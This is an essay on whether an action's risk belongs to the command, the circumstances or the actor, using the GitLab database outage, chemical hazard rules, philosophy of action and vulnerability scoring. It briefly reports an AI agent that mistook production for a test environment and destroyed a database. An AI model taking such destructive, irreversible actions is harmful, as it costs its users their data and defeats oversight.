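# Whether riskiness is a property of an action or of the context and the actor

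## The question and its terms

People who supervise dangerous work often sort actions by risk. A computer administrator may keep a list of commands that need a second person's approval. The developer of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands itself, has to decide which steps the agent may take alone. Both rely on some idea of a "high-risk action". But the same command can have no important effect on one occasion and ruin a company on another, so it is unclear whether "high-risk" describes the action, the circumstances, the actor, or some relation among them.

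### One command, two machines

An administrator might run a command that permanently deletes a directory and everything in it on a machine where the directory holds temporary files, freeing some disk space. If the administrator later runs the same command on a machine where the directory of that name holds the only copy of the company's production database, it destroys the live data that customers use.

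Something close to this happened on 31 January 2017 at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, according to its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). GitLab kept its data on a primary database server and a continuously updated copy on a secondary. Around 23:00 the secondary fell too far behind to catch up. The standard repair is to empty the secondary's data directory and copy everything over again, so an engineer emptied it. The copying tool then hung without explanation. At about 23:30 an engineer, suspecting leftover files, tried to wipe the directory again but wiped the one on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed and stopped the process after a second or two, by which point about 300 GB had been deleted.

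How bad this was depended on facts nobody had checked. There were no daily backups because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, and the mail system had been rejecting its error messages. Most of the data survived because an engineer had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier to prepare a load test. The next most recent copy was almost a day old. GitLab lost about six hours of changes to its database, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

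The wipe at 23:00 was blameless as a repair, but it also removed the only other live copy, so half an hour later there was no second server to switch to. Even the harmless run was harmless only as long as nothing happened to the primary before the repair was finished.

What made one wipe more dangerous than the other? The operation was the same, but the state of the world differed, since one machine held a stale copy and the other held the original. The actor matters too, because at 23:30 the engineer was mistaken about which machine would receive the command, and someone who had checked would not have run it. (AI systems also make this mistake. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an AI agent mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database.) Or perhaps the danger comes from the combination of a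 destructive command and data that has no other copy.

Five terms need definitions before anyone can choose among these answers. A *command* is the text or movement that an actor issues, described without its surroundings, such as "delete this directory". An *action* is what the actor does by issuing a command on a particular occasion. At 23:30 the engineer emptied a directory, tried to repair the copying process and destroyed a production database. Philosophers disagree about whether that is one action or several. The *state* is how the world is at the moment of acting, including facts nobody has checked, such as the empty backup store. The *context* is everything relevant besides the command and the actor, including the state, the earlier steps, the purpose and the permissions given. The *actor* is the person, program or AI system that acts, with its authority, skill and intentions.

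### Hazard and risk

Chemical regulators face the same difficulty, and they handle it by distinguishing *hazard* from *risk*, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, whether or not anything is exposed to it. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, in a given situation. The United Nations (2024), in its worldwide system for classifying chemicals, ties hazard to a substance's intrinsic properties, such as its capacity to burn, corrode or interfere with normal biological processes. Risk arises only with exposure, which the document expresses as hazard × exposure = risk. The European Chemicals Agency, in its *Introductory Guidance on the CLP Regulation* (2019), tells suppliers not to confuse classification, which reflects intrinsic hazard, with risk assessment, which relates that hazard to the actual exposure of people or the environment.

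Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use to make glues, resins, furniture and many other products. EU regulators have both classified the gas itself and restricted the sale of goods that release it. According to a European Commission regulation on formaldehyde, EU law puts it in carcinogen category 1B, meaning that regulators presume it can cause cancer in humans. That category is the same for every use, but the sales limits depend on the product. Under ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH*, since 6 August 2026 suppliers may not, with some exceptions, put furniture or wood-based articles on the market if they release more than 0.062 milligrams of formaldehyde per cubic metre under set test conditions. For other articles the limit is 0.080 milligrams.

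The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2025) assessed human exposure to the gas under 63 conditions of use and found that 58 of them, 50 occupational and 8 consumer, contributed significantly to an unreasonable risk to health. The 58 include business but not consumer use of laundry and dishwashing products, and consumer but not business use of paper products and toys. The molecule is the same in every use, but people breathe in or touch different amounts of it for different lengths of time. Workers without protective equipment face the greatest risk, and articles release the most gas when they are new.

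Yet the agency also issued one verdict on the whole substance, that formaldehyde "presents an unreasonable risk" under its conditions of use, and it kept that verdict in a revised draft of December 2025. The verdict summarizes many facts about uses, though a hurried reader could take it for a fact about the gas. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* includes the caution that the risks "may not apply to everyone, everywhere".

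Hazard labels can also mislead because a high category need not mean a large danger. When processed meat received a cancer classification, *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), explained that the categories grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at all. They do not measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. A "high-risk" label on a command can be misread in the same way. It could mean that the command is known to be capable of harm, that it could do great harm, or that it probably will do harm.

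The delete command fits the chemical scheme fairly well. Its hazard is its capacity to destroy whatever the directory holds, which it has on every machine where it works. Exposure corresponds to the presence of data that somebody values and cannot recover. If the directory holds only temporary files, there is almost no exposure, though the hazard is unchanged.

But the line between hazard and exposure is less firm than the formula suggests, as a long dispute over titanium dioxide showed. In 2019 the European Commission classed the white pigment as a suspected carcinogen by inhalation, though only as a powder in which at least 1% consists of particles ten micrometres across or smaller. Manufacturers and users sued, and the EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022, partly over the reliability of a key study. It also held that the harm arose because so many particles had collected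 in the lungs that the lungs could no longer clear them, and not from an intrinsic property of the substance. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the higher court on the appeal, thought this too narrow and would have counted hazards that arise from a specific form, physical state or use. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the higher court upheld the annulment because the agency's risk committee had not considered every relevant factor in assessing the study. It did not decide the question of intrinsic properties.

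So even people who classify hazards professionally disagree about how much of the circumstances a hazard may include. The same question arises for commands. The delete command's lack of a confirmation prompt is probably part of its own hazard, since that is how the command works. It is harder to say whether the hazard also includes the fact that the command runs with an administrator's rights.

### Measures of what is at stake

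A *criticality measure* is any rule that gives a number or grade to show how much is at stake in an action or a moment of choice. The main candidates differ in the information they take in:

- c(a) takes in the command alone.
- c(s, a) takes in the state as well.
- c(h, s, a, i) adds the history and the actor's identity.

Here c is the grade, a is the command, and s is the state in which the actor issues it. The history h is the record of what came before, including the instructions and permissions the actor received. The letter i identifies the actor and so also represents the actor's authority, skill and intentions.

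Where one number is needed, the usual choice is the expected harm. For a command in a state it is

c(s, a) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · L(o),

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | s, a) is the probability of an outcome if the actor issues command a in state s, and L(o) is the loss which that outcome brings. Suppose that losing a database for good would cost €1 million, and that its engineers are 99% sure their backups work. Leaving aside the cost of the interruption, they would put the expected harm of wiping the primary server at €10,000. If the backups have in fact been failing, as GitLab's had, and no other copy exists, the figure is €1 million. The formula has not changed, and neither has the command. The engineers had a wrong estimate of s, and in practice an estimate of s is all that anyone has.

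A *context-free measure* has the form c(a). It gives an action the same grade in every state, so it is the special case of c(s, a) that stays constant as s varies. Whether a measure can leave out the context therefore depends on how much the stakes change when the same command is run in a different state. For the delete command, they range from almost nothing to the loss of a business, and the argument against context-free measures is based on this variation. For a command that prints today's date, the stakes hardly change. We cannot tell from one example how common each kind of command is.

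The contributions of h and i are less obvious. If s were a complete description of the world, it would already include the effects of earlier steps, such as the secondary server being empty by 23:30. History is useful because nobody has a complete description. An onlooker with a record of the earlier wipe would have known that the primary server now mattered more than usual. History can also affect whether an act is allowed, for example when it includes an instruction to repair one particular machine.

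The actor's identity can change the expected loss even when the command and the state of the servers are identical. One reason is that actors differ in what they do next. The engineer at GitLab saw the mistake and stopped the process within seconds, whereas an unattended script would have run to the end. Actors also differ in their permissions. An account without permission to alter the primary's files could have issued the same command there with no effect.

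### What people want a measure for

The grades help someone decide which actions to permit without further thought, which to check first and which to forbid, because attention is too scarce to check everything. Grading an action too low can lead to a disaster, while grading it too high can prevent useful work. The delete command is often useful. The repair at 23:00 required an empty directory, so a ban on deleting database directories would have prevented the repair as well as the accident.

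After the outage, GitLab decided to make it more obvious to engineers which host they were using, "instead of preventing production engineers from running certain commands". It reasoned that a safer version of the delete command would guard against one slip but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data. It also began taking snapshots every hour. Neither remedy changes the command. The clearer display improves the actor's knowledge of the state, and the snapshots change the state so that a mistake does less damage.

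GitLab could do that because it ran the machines. Often somebody has to set the grade long before the context exists. A manufacturer labels a drum without knowing who will open it, and the designer of a permission system writes its rules months before anybody types a particular command. The attraction of c(a) is that anyone can work it out in advance, with little effort and without a trustworthy report on the state of the machine.

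Whether regulators warn people about a chemical's hazard or its risk depends on the audience. Under the United Nations system for labelling chemicals, the hazard label on a pharmaceutical is meant for the workers who make or transport it. Patients instead get information about the risk of the prescribed dose, which a drug regulator has already assessed and found acceptable.

### Three positions

One answer is that risk belongs to the action. Deleting is dangerous and printing the date is not, and an administrator who knows nothing about a machine still has good reason to treat them differently. If this is right, c(a) captures what matters, and the context supplies at most a correction. One objection is that the same deletion was safe on the secondary server. A defender can answer that "deleting the only copy" and "deleting a spare copy" are different actions, each with its own fixed riskiness.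 This saves the position, but the description of the action now includes the state, which nobody can determine from the command alone.

Another answer puts the risk in the situation. A company whose data sits on one disk with no working backup is in danger before anyone types a command, and a disk failure would hurt it as surely as a careless engineer would. On this view, risk ratings should apply to the situation, since the command is only one of many possible triggers. The difficulty is that most commands issued in a dangerous situation are harmless. At 23:30, an engineer could have listed the primary's files without losing any of them.

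The third position treats risk as a relation. In *A relational theory of risk*, Boholm and Corvellec (2011) hold that risk links a "risk object", which poses the threat, to an "object at risk", which has value, and that this link depends on contingent circumstances and some causal path. Their 2015 paper, *The role of valuation practices for risk identification*, applies the idea in a case study of risk management and emphasizes the value people place on the object at risk.

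Their theory describes how people come to regard something as a risk, and taken strictly it fits the GitLab case badly. The engineer did not regard the command as a threat to the primary database, even though the database was in great danger. *Risk, Danger, and Trust*, a later article on the theory, distinguishes dangerous threats from risky ones and holds that a person's response depends partly on whether they trust the threatening object. The version considered here still requires a threat, a valued thing and a causal path between them, but it does not require anyone to have noticed them.

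It also claims that part of the relation can be stated in advance, which Boholm and Corvellec do not need to claim. We may be able to know what a command can destroy, and whether anyone can undo the damage, before it runs on any particular machine, much as we know formaldehyde's category before any particular person inhales it. If so, a grade for the command alone would be incomplete but still useful. How useful it would be depends on how much this advance knowledge narrows down the expected harm, which may not be much for a command whose harm ranges from nothing to a million euros.

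## What counts as the same action

We can say that the same action was safe on one machine and ruinous on another only if we can tell when two actions are the same. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly over the seemingly easier question of how many actions take place when somebody does something on a single occasion. The answer affects whether "emptying a directory" and "destroying the company's database" name one action with one level of danger, or two actions whose danger may differ.

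### One action, many descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source and has told him so. The people in the house run a murderous regime, and the poisoner hopes that better rulers will replace them. The man is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Anscombe asked whether these are four actions or one.

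She answered that there is only one action. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) quotes her reason, which is that moving the arm "is, in these circumstances, operating the pump", and in these circumstances it is also replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. Each description depends on wider circumstances than the one before. The handle has to work a pump, the pump has to feed the house, and the water has to contain poison. Without the poison, the man's arm would move the same way, but he would not be poisoning anybody.

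A person can also know what he is doing under one description and not under another. Anscombe's example, in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, is a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak, or that it belongs to Smith. His sawing the plank and his sawing Smith's plank are the same action. Similarly, the GitLab engineer who wiped the wrong server knew that the command would empty a database directory, but not that the directory belonged to the primary server.

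The American philosopher Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, he identified the action with the movement of the body and held that "the rest is up to nature", so the same movement would have alerted nobody if there had been no prowler.

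On this view, an action is a particular event that happens once, in one set of circumstances. So "the same action, safe here and dangerous there" cannot refer to a particular action. The two wipes at GitLab were separate events that fit the same description. Whether riskiness varies from one occasion to the next then depends on which description we assess.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) notes that when a robot pours boiling water from a kettle, the tilt, flow rate and trajectory are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The two pours are the same if described as movements but different if described by where the water goes. Makers of older factory robots could consider the movement alone because they knew the arm's path and held the context fixed, using a cage or a laser tripwire to keep people out of reach. In a kitchen the context is not fixed, and Barez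 proposes zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, whatever the AI model controlling them outputs.

### A different act for every description

Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), gave the opposite answer. For him an act is an agent's exemplifying of a property at a time. If we write an act as [x, P, t], for agent x, property P and time t, then

[x, P, t] = [y, Q, u] only if x = y, P = Q and t = u.

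Moving one's arm and poisoning a household are different properties, so Anscombe's man performs both acts, and a pumping and a replenishing as well.

Goldman had serious arguments for this view, though it sounds extravagant. Suppose Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. The shooting happened twelve hours before the death, yet it seems false that Donald killed Alvin twelve hours before Alvin died. If the shooting has a property that the killing lacks, they cannot be one event. Donald's pulling the trigger also caused the gun to fire, but it would be odd to say that his killing Alvin did, and Davidson's own test for whether events are identical was whether they have the same causes and effects. Goldman also pointed to the word "by". We turn on a light by flipping a switch, but we do not flip the switch by turning on the light, whereas identity holds in both directions.

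Defenders of the single action reply that a sentence can sound odd and still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "a man married his widow", which is true because she became his widow only later. They also object that Goldman's rule creates too many acts. If a man smiles while pumping water at noon, his pumping, his pumping at noon and his pumping with a smile apparently count as three acts. Pfeifer, who defends the single action, adds that Goldman's own shooting case raises a problem for his view. If killing somebody consists in causing a death, and pulling the trigger caused the death, it is hard to see what makes the killing a separate act from pulling the trigger.

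Whichever side is right, Goldman still had to explain how all these acts are connected, and he did so with a relation he called generation. Flipping the switch generates turning on the light because it causes the light to go on. Putting an arm out of a car window generates signalling because a traffic rule gives the gesture that meaning. The most useful kind here is simple generation, which involves neither a cause nor a rule. If George has just jumped 6 feet, then a jump of 6 feet 3 inches generates the act of outjumping George. The jumper moves no differently because of George, but the jump counts as outjumping him only because his was shorter.

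Emptying a directory generates the act of destroying the only copy of a database in roughly this way. So Goldman can say that somebody who wiped the last copy performed two acts, and that only the second was dangerous in itself. But the first act generates the second only in certain circumstances, so even if riskiness belongs to the second act, a supervisor has to check those circumstances to know whether it is about to happen. A supervisor who follows Anscombe has to check the same things, so the dispute about how many acts took place matters to metaphysics but does not reduce the amount of checking.

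Ordinary intuition also can't tell us which descriptions pick out the same act. In experiments published in 2012, Ulatowski found that people distinguish between actions differently depending on whether the outcome is morally good or bad. He concluded that no single account of how to count actions seems to apply everywhere. This should make us wary of intuitions about accidents, because if a bad outcome changes how people separate one action from another, that separation is hardly independent evidence of where the danger lay.

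### Putting the context into the description

Someone who holds that risk is a property of actions can accept all of this and reply that the action, described more fully, is "deleting the only copy", which is dangerous wherever it occurs. This reply is partly right. Many moral and legal rules describe actions in this fuller way. A rule against murder, for example, defines the act by more than the movement of a hand. Somebody can also write "never delete the only copy" without knowing anything about a particular machine, and the rule will apply even to machines that nobody has built yet.

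Deleting the only copy of something is not always dangerous. People delete the only copy of a shopping list every day, so we might narrow the description to "the only copy of data that somebody values". That still covers a file its owner could recreate in ten minutes, so we add "and cannot easily recreate". The description now fits a thief's only copy of a list of stolen passwords, which the thief values but everyone else would want deleted. Each added condition is another fact about the surroundings, and the description becomes reliable only when it includes every circumstance that bears on the harm.

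If we define the full description of an action as the pair d = (s, a), we can write the measure c(s, a) as c(d) and say that it depends on the action alone. This proves little, because we can do it for any measure. The state is now part of d, and whoever computes the grade still needs to know it.

It would help if a command included more of its context, such as the name of the server it applies to, but no wording of the command would reveal that the backups had been failing.

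A second danger is describing the act too fully. Anscombe and Davidson allow descriptions that include what the act later causes. Once Alvin is dead, "killing Alvin" is a true description of what Donald did at noon. If we grade the riskiness of acts under such descriptions, every act counts as either certain to end badly or perfectly safe, depending on how it ended. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone would then have taken no risk, which is absurd. So a description used to grade risk has to include the relevant state at the moment of acting and leave out the outcome.

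### Keys, locks and copies of a command

A vase is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, which means roughly that the thing would behave in a certain way if certain conditions arose. Hazard is also a disposition. A disposition is intrinsic if every perfect duplicate of the thing must share it, and extrinsic if a perfect duplicate might lack it. Fragility seems intrinsic, since a perfect copy of a fragile vase would also be fragile.

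Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions are extrinsic, such as a key's power to open a particular door. This power has everything she requires of a disposition. It shows itself in an event (the door opens) under certain circumstances (somebody turns the key in the lock). The key would open the door in those circumstances, and we describe this with a dispositional word, "power". If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses its power to open the door, although the key itself hasn't changed.

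The delete command is like the key. Running the same command, character for character, on a different server changes the expected harm. If the company gains a second working copy of its data, wiping the first becomes less risky, even though the command is the same. McKitrick also counts vulnerability as an extrinsic disposition, and the database's vulnerability fits that description. GitLab's hourly snapshots made the database less vulnerable without changing any of its records.

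Others deny that extrinsic dispositions exist. Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, argues for a simpler definition, on which an object has a disposition if, under a certain condition, it would interact with another object in a certain way. He thinks this fits better with the usual definitions of "intrinsic", and with the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. On this view, it is natural to say that the key only ever had the power to open locks of a certain shape, and that it keeps this power after the locksmith comes because only the door has changed. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses paired dispositions, where two things are disposed to respond to each other and jointly produce the response. A key and its lock are a fair example.

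I find no need to settle this in order to grade a command, since both sides agree on what changes.

A defender of intrinsic dispositions can say that the delete command's hazard is one of them and is the same on both servers. But the expected harm differs between the servers, so it cannot be that disposition. Riskiness is therefore either an extrinsic disposition or a relation between the command and the machine. Either way, a perfect copy of a risky command can be safe. Even the hazard may be less intrinsic than it looks, because a line of text deletes nothing until a program interprets it as an instruction.

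### One deletion, three rates of harm

Calculating expected harm requires a probability, which again depends on how the action is described. Suppose that a company logged 10,000 directory deletions last year, and that each harmful one cost €1 million. Tonight a senior engineer is about to delete a database directory. The figures below are invented.

| Class that tonight's deletion belongs to | Deletions | Harmful | Rate | Expected harm |
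|---|---|---|---|---|
| All directory deletions | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | €2,000 |
| Deletions of database directories | 400 | 12 | 3% | €30,000 |
| Deletions by senior engineers | 2,000 | 2 | 0.1% | €1,000 |

Tonight's deletion belongs to all three classes, and the highest estimate is thirty times the lowest. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change with the class we place it in.

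We could combine the classes and count only the times senior engineers deleted database directories, but that may leave too few cases for a reliable rate. Suppose there were 30 and none did any harm. The rate would be 0%, but a single accident would have made it 3.3%. If we keep narrowing the class until it contains only tonight's deletion, the rate will be either 0% or 100%, and we won't know which until after the deletion.

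Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a frequency, a degree of belief or a physical tendency. He proposes taking conditional probability as basic. On this view, tonight's deletion has no unconditional probability of doing harm. It has one probability given that it is a database deletion and another given that a senior engineer is doing it, and these do not contradict each other. He concedes that this leaves open which of them we should act on.

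The reference class problem is somewhat easier to handle when grading thousands of commands than when judging one. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem when we make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single individual. For example, if two forecasters disagree about thousands of deletions, those deletions form a large class whose outcomes will show that at least one forecaster is badly off, which the outcome of a single deletion cannot do.

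### The doctor and the three drugs

Even after a reference class has been chosen, "how risky was it?" can have two correct answers. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. Suppose B is in fact the cure.

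Suppose a complete cure counts as a loss of 0, partial relief as a loss of 1 and death as a loss of 1,000, and that A is certain to bring partial relief. Given the facts, the losses are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1,000 for C, so B is the best choice. Given Jill's evidence, the expected losses are 1 for A and 500 each for B and C, so A is by far the best choice. Jill should surely prescribe A. She knows that one of the other two drugs would do better, but she would be reckless to try either.

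The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" to deal with cases of this sort. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* explains them, an act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives them decisive reasons to believe, and whose beliefs were true. The belief-relative sense depends on what the person actually believes. Parfit warned that people who ignore these distinctions "may needlessly disagree".

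Risk divides in much the same way. Fact-relative risk is the expected harm given the true state of the world when the action is taken. It can fall between zero and certainty, since a drug might kill one patient in a hundred for reasons that nothing in the present state determines. Evidence-relative risk is the expected harm given what some evaluator has reason to believe. The engineer who wiped GitLab's primary server mistook it for another server, so the risk was small relative to that belief but very large relative to the facts.

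Now suppose a pharmacist has read a laboratory report that identifies B as the cure. Jill puts the probability that B would kill John at 50%, and the pharmacist puts it at practically nothing. If J is Jill's evidence and K is the pharmacist's, then

P(death | B, J) = 0.5 and P(death | B, K) ≈ 0.

Jill and the pharmacist are both right, because they are estimating different quantities. Some estimates are still better than others. Jill would be wrong to say 5%, given her own evidence. The pharmacist's estimate is the better one to act on, and Jill should adopt it as soon as she reads the report.

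What counts as *available* evidence is less clear. If Jill could learn the answer by calling the pharmacist, the pharmacist's report may or may not be part of her evidence before she calls. If it is, prescribing A looks too cautious, but if it isn't, she can keep her evidence-relative risk simple by not calling. GitLab's backup store raises the same difficulty, because anyone who had looked would have found it empty. An evaluator who calls a deletion low-risk because the backups are presumably fine may be reasoning correctly from the evidence at hand and still deserve blame for not checking them.

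A context-free grade also has a respectable meaning in these terms. Suppose an evaluator knows that somebody has issued command a and knows nothing else. The right estimate is then an average over the states in which people issue it:

c(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · c(s, a).

In the invented company, this figure is the €2,000 in the top row of the table. It is correct for someone who knows only that a directory is about to be deleted. An evaluator who can also see that the directory holds a database should not use it.

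## Scoring a command without its context

Supervisors use context-free grades, such as the €2,000 for any deletion at the invented company, to decide what to do about particular commands on particular machines. A short argument suggests that some of the grades must then be wrong:

1. A context-free measure gives each command one number.
2. At least one command has a different expected harm in two states.
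3. So that command's number is wrong in at least one of the two.

### What the argument assumes

A score based only on the command is, by definition, the same in every context. Adding detail to the command, such as the server's name, helps only if the harm of the longer command does not also vary with context. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office workflows for AI agents. The last step is identical in both workflows of a pair, details included, but it complies with company rules in one and breaks them in the other. For instance, sending an email campaign to an outside marketing platform is routine unless an earlier step has put internal pricing information into the draft. The pairs show that such commands exist, but not how common they are. A checker given only the last step caught 9% of the violations.

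One example is enough to show that expected harm varies, and the two wipes at GitLab are such an example, at least for an evaluator who could see which server each command would reach.

If a command's expected harm is x in one state and y in another, any single score is off by at least |x − y|/2 in one of them. The midpoint is off by exactly that much in both. For a wipe that does no damage on one machine and €1 million of damage on another, every score is therefore off by at least €500,000 on one of them. For a command that prints the date, the minimum error is almost zero. So the argument is sound, but it matters only for commands whose harm varies a lot between states.

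It also assumes that the number is supposed to match the expected harm each time a command is run. A defender can reply that a grade only has to rank commands correctly, or be right on average.

### Grades that only rank

A supervisor with time to check ten commands a day needs to find the ten most dangerous ones. A measure could be wrong about how dangerous each command is and still rank the commands correctly.

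The right order can also depend on the state. Suppose an operator might either delete a directory or restart a server. At midday, when the server is busy and the directory holds temporary files, the restart is worse because it interrupts thousands of users. At night, when the server is idle and the directory holds the only copy of a database, the deletion is far worse. Any fixed order would be wrong in one of these cases. A fixed order is safe only when one command is at least as bad as the other in every state. For example, emptying a directory is always at least as bad as deleting one file in it.

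A ranking of commands also can't distinguish between two uses of the same command, or between two commands with the same grade. This causes trouble in computer security, where organizations learn of many more flaws in their software than they can investigate. A common grade for these flaws is CVSS, a score from 0 to 10. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, from the security non-profit FIRST, bases the main part of the score, called the base score, on features of the flaw that do not change with time, and has scorers suppose the worst harm it could reasonably do on any system that has it. The base score is the same whether the flaw is on a bank's main server or on a machine that nobody uses.

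Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested how well the CVSS score picks out the flaws that attackers go on to exploit. They took 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, reconstructed each flaw's score as it stood 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws. Of those places, 1,678 went to flaws tied at 9.8, with earlier publications chosen first. The list contained 5 of the 40 flaws that the US government added to its catalogue of exploited flaws over the next 180 days, and no tie-breaking rule could have raised that number above 9. A list of the same length based on EPSS, a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, contained 16.

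For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, CVSS caught 4 of 11 and EPSS caught 3, but a different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5. These numbers are too small to settle much. The comparison is also a little unfair to CVSS, which measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. EPSS adds information about what attackers are doing at the time, but like CVSS, it doesn't account for the state of a particular organization's machines. Ties are still a problem, because when thousands of flaws share a score, something else has to determine which of them get attention, and here it was the publication date.

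One vulnerability in the study had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication and 8.8 at 30 days, because a different assessor's score had taken precedence. So a score can depend on who assigns it, even when it is based on characteristics that are supposed to be constant. Over the same three weeks, the vulnerability's EPSS estimate rose from 3.5% to 63.8%, and it was added to the government's catalogue in March 2026.

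Coarse grades make ranking harder still. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with the tables that many organizations use to combine grades of probability and severity. These include range compression, where very different risks get the same grade, and risk inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher grade.

### Right on average

The following figures are an illustration. A company's staff delete 1,000 directories in a year. 999 of the deletions cost 1 unit each, perhaps for a few minutes' work restoring something, and one costs 1,000,000. The average is

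(999 × 1 + 1 × 1,000,000) / 1,000 = 1,000.999,

or about 1,001. That is a thousand times too high for 999 of the deletions and a thousand times too low for the other one. An insurer that covered all 1,000 deletions would still be content with it, because premiums of 1,001 each would pay for the year's losses. If somebody has to treat every deletion alike and will bear the total, being right on average is all that matters.

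There is also a precise sense in which the average is the best context-free number. Let H be the harm of a deletion, which varies with the state, let μ be its average, and let k be whatever number we give the command. The average squared error is

E[(H − k)²] = Var(H) + (μ − k)².

Only the last term depends on k, and it disappears when k = μ. The remaining error is the variance of the harm across states, which no context-free number can remove. In the illustration, the variance is about 999 million, so the standard deviation is about 31,607, more than thirty times the average harm. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) shows more generally that the probability conditional on the available information minimizes the squared error. If the command is the only information available, that probability is an average over the states.

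The best context-free grade depends on how we penalize errors. For the same 1,000 deletions, it is 1,001 if we minimize squared error and 1, the median, if we minimize absolute error, which gives less weight to very large mistakes.

The average also depends on how people use the command, so a grade calculated from last year's deletions partly reflects how staff used it that year. If the company starts deleting more directories on its live servers, μ goes up, even though the command does the same thing in each state as before.

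Forecasters have a related distinction. A forecaster who gives every one of the 1,000 deletions a 0.1% chance of disaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that disasters happen as often as the forecasts imply. But these forecasts are no help in finding the bad deletion. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, has a standard breakdown, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives:

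Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much the frequency of disasters differs between cases that received different forecasts, so it is zero if every case receives the same forecast. Uncertainty depends only on how common disasters are overall. Here the score is 0 − 0 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. A forecaster who always knew which deletion was bad would score 0, which is less than a thousandth better, so an evaluator who looks only at the overall score could easily miss that these forecasts are useless.

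### The worst case

Instead of the average, we could give each command the highest expected harm it has in any state:

c(a) = maxₛ c(s, a).

The worst-case grade for the deletions is 1,000,000. It never understates the harm, as long as the evaluator has not overlooked a state, and it does not change when people start using the command differently. But it overstates the harm by 999,999 in 999 of the 1,000 cases.

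Scoring a command by its worst case also tends to give too many commands the same grade. Reading a file is usually harmless, but the file might contain the password to a bank's payment system. With enough searching, we can find a disastrous case for nearly any useful command. CVSS limits this by having scorers assume a *reasonable* worst case, yet of the 15,141 flaws from early 2026 that Martinuz and Ceravolo considered, 1,434 scored exactly 9.8.

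CVSS has an optional part that adjusts the base score to a particular organization. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD, publishes base scores but does not assess that part, which would be hard to do for thousands of organizations. The people who own the machines have to make the adjustment themselves, and those who don't are using a score that assumes the worst case.

### What the context is worth

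Suppose the company can ask a reviewer before each deletion. Asking costs 50, and the reviewer always stops the bad deletion and lets the others through.

| Rule | Cost of asking | Cost of the deletions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 1,000,999 | 1,000,999 |
| Always ask | 50,000 | 999 | 50,999 |
| Ask only in the dangerous state | 50 | 999 | 1,049 |

A supervisor who sees only a context-free grade cannot follow the last rule, because all 1,000 deletions get the same grade. Asking about only a random share q of them is worse than asking about all of them, because the expected total is 1,000,999 − 950,000q, which is lowest at q = 1.

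The average is enough to identify the better of the two available rules. Asking costs 50 and prevents an average loss of 1,000, so the supervisor should always ask. That saves 950,000, while perfect knowledge of the state would save 999,950, so caution that ignores the context achieves 95% of the possible benefit. Knowing the state would save a further 49,950 by cutting the cost of asking from 50,000 to 50.

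Context matters much more when asking is expensive. If each review costs 2,000, always asking costs 2,000,999 in total, which is more than never asking. The best rule that ignores context is therefore never to ask, which lets the disaster happen. A supervisor who recognizes the dangerous state asks only once, for a total cost of 2,999.

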